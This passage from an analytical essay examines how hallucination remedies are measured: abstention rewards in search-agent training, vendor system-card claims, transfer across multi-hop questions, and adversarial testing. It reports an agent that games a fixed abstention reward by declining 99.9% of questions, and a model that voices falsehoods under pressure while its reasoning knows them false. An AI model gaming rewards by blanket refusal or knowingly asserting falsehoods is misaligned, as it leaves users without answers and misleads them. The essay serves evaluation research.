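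Such training normally gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing. The researchers added a reward *r* for abstaining. A model with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* if it answers, so it should abstain when *p* is below *r*. With a fixed *r*, this is equivalent to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed, because subtracting *r* from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − *r* gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*r*/(1 − *r*) for a wrong answer.

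Their own method sets a different reward for each question. They measured how often an earlier version of the agent answered each training question correctly, counting anything below 5% as 5%. If that share is *p*, the starting reward for abstaining is

*r* = 1 − *p*^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question the agent gets right 20% of the time, abstaining earns 0.8 when γ is 1, but only about 0.28 when γ is 0.2. Lower values therefore encourage the agent to keep trying. During training, the program also lowers the reward if the agent abstains more than these estimates predict, and raises it if the agent abstains less.

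The researchers compared this adaptive reward with a fixed one and with two ways of changing the training data. The first added refusals to the sessions the model imitated, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The second added unanswerable questions to the reinforcement learning data. The table gives averages over the three question sets.

| Training | Correct | Wrong (calc.) | Abstained | Error rate among answers |
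|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 44% |
| 10% refusals to imitate | 52.5% | 36.6% | 10.9% | 41% |
| 30% unanswerable questions | 55.7% | 42.5% | 1.8% | 43% |
| Fixed reward, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 35% |
| Fixed reward, 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% | 25% |
| Adaptive reward, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 34% |
| Adaptive reward, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 26% |

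The researchers recommend setting γ, the reward for abstaining, to 0.2. Compared with no reward, this removed 15.7 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 2.3 correct ones. Random abstention at the same coverage would have left about 36% of questions answered wrong and only 45% answered correctly, so the agent chose which questions to decline far better than chance.

Accuracy therefore fell slightly. The true loss may be a little larger, because the recommended setting was the best of several. Linear interpolation between the results for the two neighboring settings, 0.125 and 0.25, gives a loss of about 3 points. At a γ of 1, the loss was substantial, at 9.4 points.

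The adaptive reward's advantage looks smaller in the risk-coverage comparison than in the drop from 44% to 34%. At the same coverage, a line through the fixed-reward results has an error rate only about one to three points higher than the adaptive reward's. Most of the improvement seems to come from rewarding abstention at all. The largest gaps are also the least certain, because no fixed-reward result falls between 76% and 99% coverage.

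The best setting also depends on the score. The researchers used a combined measure:

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + answers given)

F1 rose from 55.6 to 58.5 with the recommended setting. (The abstract gives this gain as 2.9%, which is the difference in points, and the introduction as 5.2%, which is the relative increase.) F1 is a lenient standard, because another answer raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1, here about 29%. By the net score, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, the adaptive reward with a γ of 1 comes out ahead, at about 30 compared with 25 for the recommended setting. If each wrong answer instead loses three points, the fixed reward of 0.8 does best.

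### OpenAI's reduction claims

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a test on three sets of prompts: typical ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A model with web access graded the responses to measure the share of claims that were false and the share of responses with at least one false claim.

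OpenAI calls the fact-heavy conversations its primary set, but the two percentages in its announcement come from the other sets. The card reports improvement on all three, with the largest on high-stakes prompts, so 52.5% is the most favorable result rather than a measure of general improvement. OpenAI also acknowledges that none of the sets measures how common hallucinations are in everyday use.

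A percentage reduction should also be reported with its starting rate. Falls from 20% to 9.5% and from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%, but the first prevents ten times as many false claims. The reduction is also usually smaller when measured by the share of responses that contain an error. If each response contains 20 independent claims and the error rate per claim falls from 5% to 2.4%, a reduction of 52%, the share of responses with an error falls from 64% to 38%, a reduction of about 40%.

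OpenAI describes the new model's responses as tighter, and shorter responses would contain fewer false claims even if the error rate per claim stayed the same. But on HealthBench Professional, a medical test in the same system card, the new model's answers were 21% longer on average. If the extra text were all true and the number of false claims stayed the same, the rate per claim would fall by about 18%. Longer answers could therefore account for some of the reduction, but probably not most of it.

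More caution is harder to rule out as an explanation, because a response that declines to answer contains no false claims and counts as error-free by both measures. The measures also don't show whether a better answer came from memory or from a search, although OpenAI says the new model is better at deciding when to search the web. The reduction could therefore reflect any of the changes in the opening table. The grading is also uncertain, because the card's hallucination section doesn't report how often the grader agreed with people, and false alarms can distort a percentage reduction.

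The user-flagged set consists of conversations included because earlier models had made errors in them. If GPT-5.3 Instant was one of those models, or shares their weaknesses, the comparison favors its successor, as does any comparison on questions chosen from a model's failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses only user-flagged conversations in its hallucination section. It reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the fastest settings with little reasoning, and is significantly less likely to repeat the specific error the user flagged. The second measure is useful only alongside the first. If a user flagged "Vienna" as Kafka's birthplace, a new model that says "Brno" is still wrong even though it hasn't repeated the error.

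Another test in the card is a closer measure of whether Astra recognizes gaps in its knowledge. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. The test resembles a multi-hop search that fails at the second hop. But an agent could report that its search tool wasn't working and still invent an answer, so researchers would also need to check the answers.

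### When a newer model answers more

In its September card, Anthropic reported the opposite kind of change. On the public questions of AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score of 57 was slightly below Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error. That score implies that Mythos 5.1 answered at most 21.5% of the questions incorrectly.

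The net scores were about equal, so Mythos 5.1 gave roughly one extra wrong answer for each extra right one. Suppose it answered ten more questions per 100 and got five right. Its net score wouldn't change, but if each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, its score would drop by ten points. Someone who checks every answer might prefer Mythos 5.1, but someone who can't should probably prefer Mythos 5.

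This looks like movement along a risk-coverage curve toward higher coverage. Mythos 5.1 could also have learned more facts but become more likely to guess when it lacked the ones it needed. Comparing the two models' full curves would show which explanation is correct.

In the same card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less than previous models. The finding comes from an automated audit of about 4,100 investigations per model, and the clearest improvement was in input hallucination, where a model misrepresents a file, a tool's output or an earlier message. This result and the factual test result can both be true, because in a multi-hop search, a model that reads its documents more accurately may make fewer errors even if it guesses more often without them. An advertiser citing the audit and a critic citing the factual test could therefore reach opposite conclusions while both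 quoting the card accurately.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5.2 reversed this change. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.2, the same underlying model, answered about 12% of its questions wrongly, but that figure comes from a later version of the test with different questions. Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment that Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in a biology exercise. This suggests weak self-assessment in research, which may not carry over to questions about established facts.

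### Gains that don't transfer

These developers' results don't separate multi-hop questions from single-fact ones. Fewer false facts should help with multi-hop questions, since one false hop can make the final answer wrong, but how much they help depends on which hops improve. Suppose a model gets each hop wrong 10% of the time, independently, and any error makes the final answer wrong.

| | Two hops: wrong | Four hops: wrong |
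|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 19.0% | 34.4% |
| Error rate halved at every hop | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| Error rate halved at the first hop only | 14.5% | 30.7% |

Halving the error rate at every hop cuts wrong answers by nearly half on both two-hop and four-hop questions. A remedy that checks only the first bridge entity cuts them by 24% on two-hop questions but by 11% on four-hop questions. A developer who tested this remedy only on two-hop questions would overestimate how much it helps on four-hop questions.

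Unnecessary abstentions, like wrongly rejected premises, become more common as chains get longer, so a remedy can become less beneficial even as its drawbacks increase.

*To Answer or to Abstain* reports an extreme example of failed transfer. The fixed reward for abstaining worked reasonably well for an agent that had already been trained to imitate good searches. When the researchers skipped that stage, a fixed reward of just 0.05 led the agent to abstain on 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. The wrong-answer share fell from 49% to about 0.1%, which looks like a large improvement unless coverage is also measured. The likely reason is that an untrained agent seldom finds the answer. If it succeeds only 3% of the time, abstaining for a guaranteed 0.05 yields a higher average reward than searching, so it never learns to search well.

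Other methods also depended on the starting point. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent abstained on 52% of questions if it had started from scratch, but on only 2% if it had imitated searches first. Even the adaptive reward failed in one setting, where γ was 1 and there was no imitation stage. The agent declined 36% of questions, yet its error rate among answers rose from 50% to about 53%. The researchers acknowledge that the best γ must be found by trial for each model and set of questions.

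Remedies can also fail to transfer between finished models: the plans that helped Qwen3-32B did little for GPT-5.1. They can fail under new conditions as well. Permission to abstain failed when Setiawan replaced missing evidence with misleading evidence.

A reduction may also be uneven across subjects. According to the paper that introduced the adaptive reward, the method could teach agents to decline more questions about underrepresented groups and minority cultures, because models tend to know less about them. The overall hallucination rate would fall, but some users would mostly get "not enough information" as an answer.

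To test whether a hallucination remedy works on unfamiliar questions, an evaluator could hold back whole question sets, subjects and chain lengths until the developer has finished tuning. New questions from the same collection are a weaker test, because they share its subjects and quirks of wording. OpenAI uses a similar design to test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in its test came from an attacker program that had supplied no training data.

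### Must the reduction survive adversarial prompts?

The strongest reason to require this is that ordinary users supply false premises without meaning to. Wang and colleagues found them in about 13% of the chatbot questions they examined. A search agent can also come across a false page when no one is attacking it, and an ordinary test wouldn't show whether the agent relies on such pages.

However, adversarial tests often measure a different weakness. When Mythos 5.1 stated falsehoods under pressure, Anthropic found that the model's reasoning had identified them as false. A model's agreement under pressure that the moon landing was faked would be a poor reason to dismiss a remedy that had taught it thousands of birthplaces.

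Requiring remedies to pass every adversarial test could also rule out some that help most people. Suppose a remedy cuts the error rate on ordinary prompts from 10% to 5% but leaves it at 40% on adversarial ones. If 13% of prompts are adversarial, the overall rate still falls from 13.9% to 9.6%. The adversarial rate would have to rise above 73% to cancel the benefit. But this calculation, like Wang and colleagues' weighting, treats all errors as equally harmful.

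Whether a developer needs an adversarial test should therefore depend on the claim. A developer who reports fewer errors on closed-book questions with true premises doesn't need one, but a developer who says that a system has become more reliable in general does, particularly if the system reads the open web. For a search agent, the most relevant tests are those with false premises and misleading documents, run alongside ordinary questions as in the two-by-two design.
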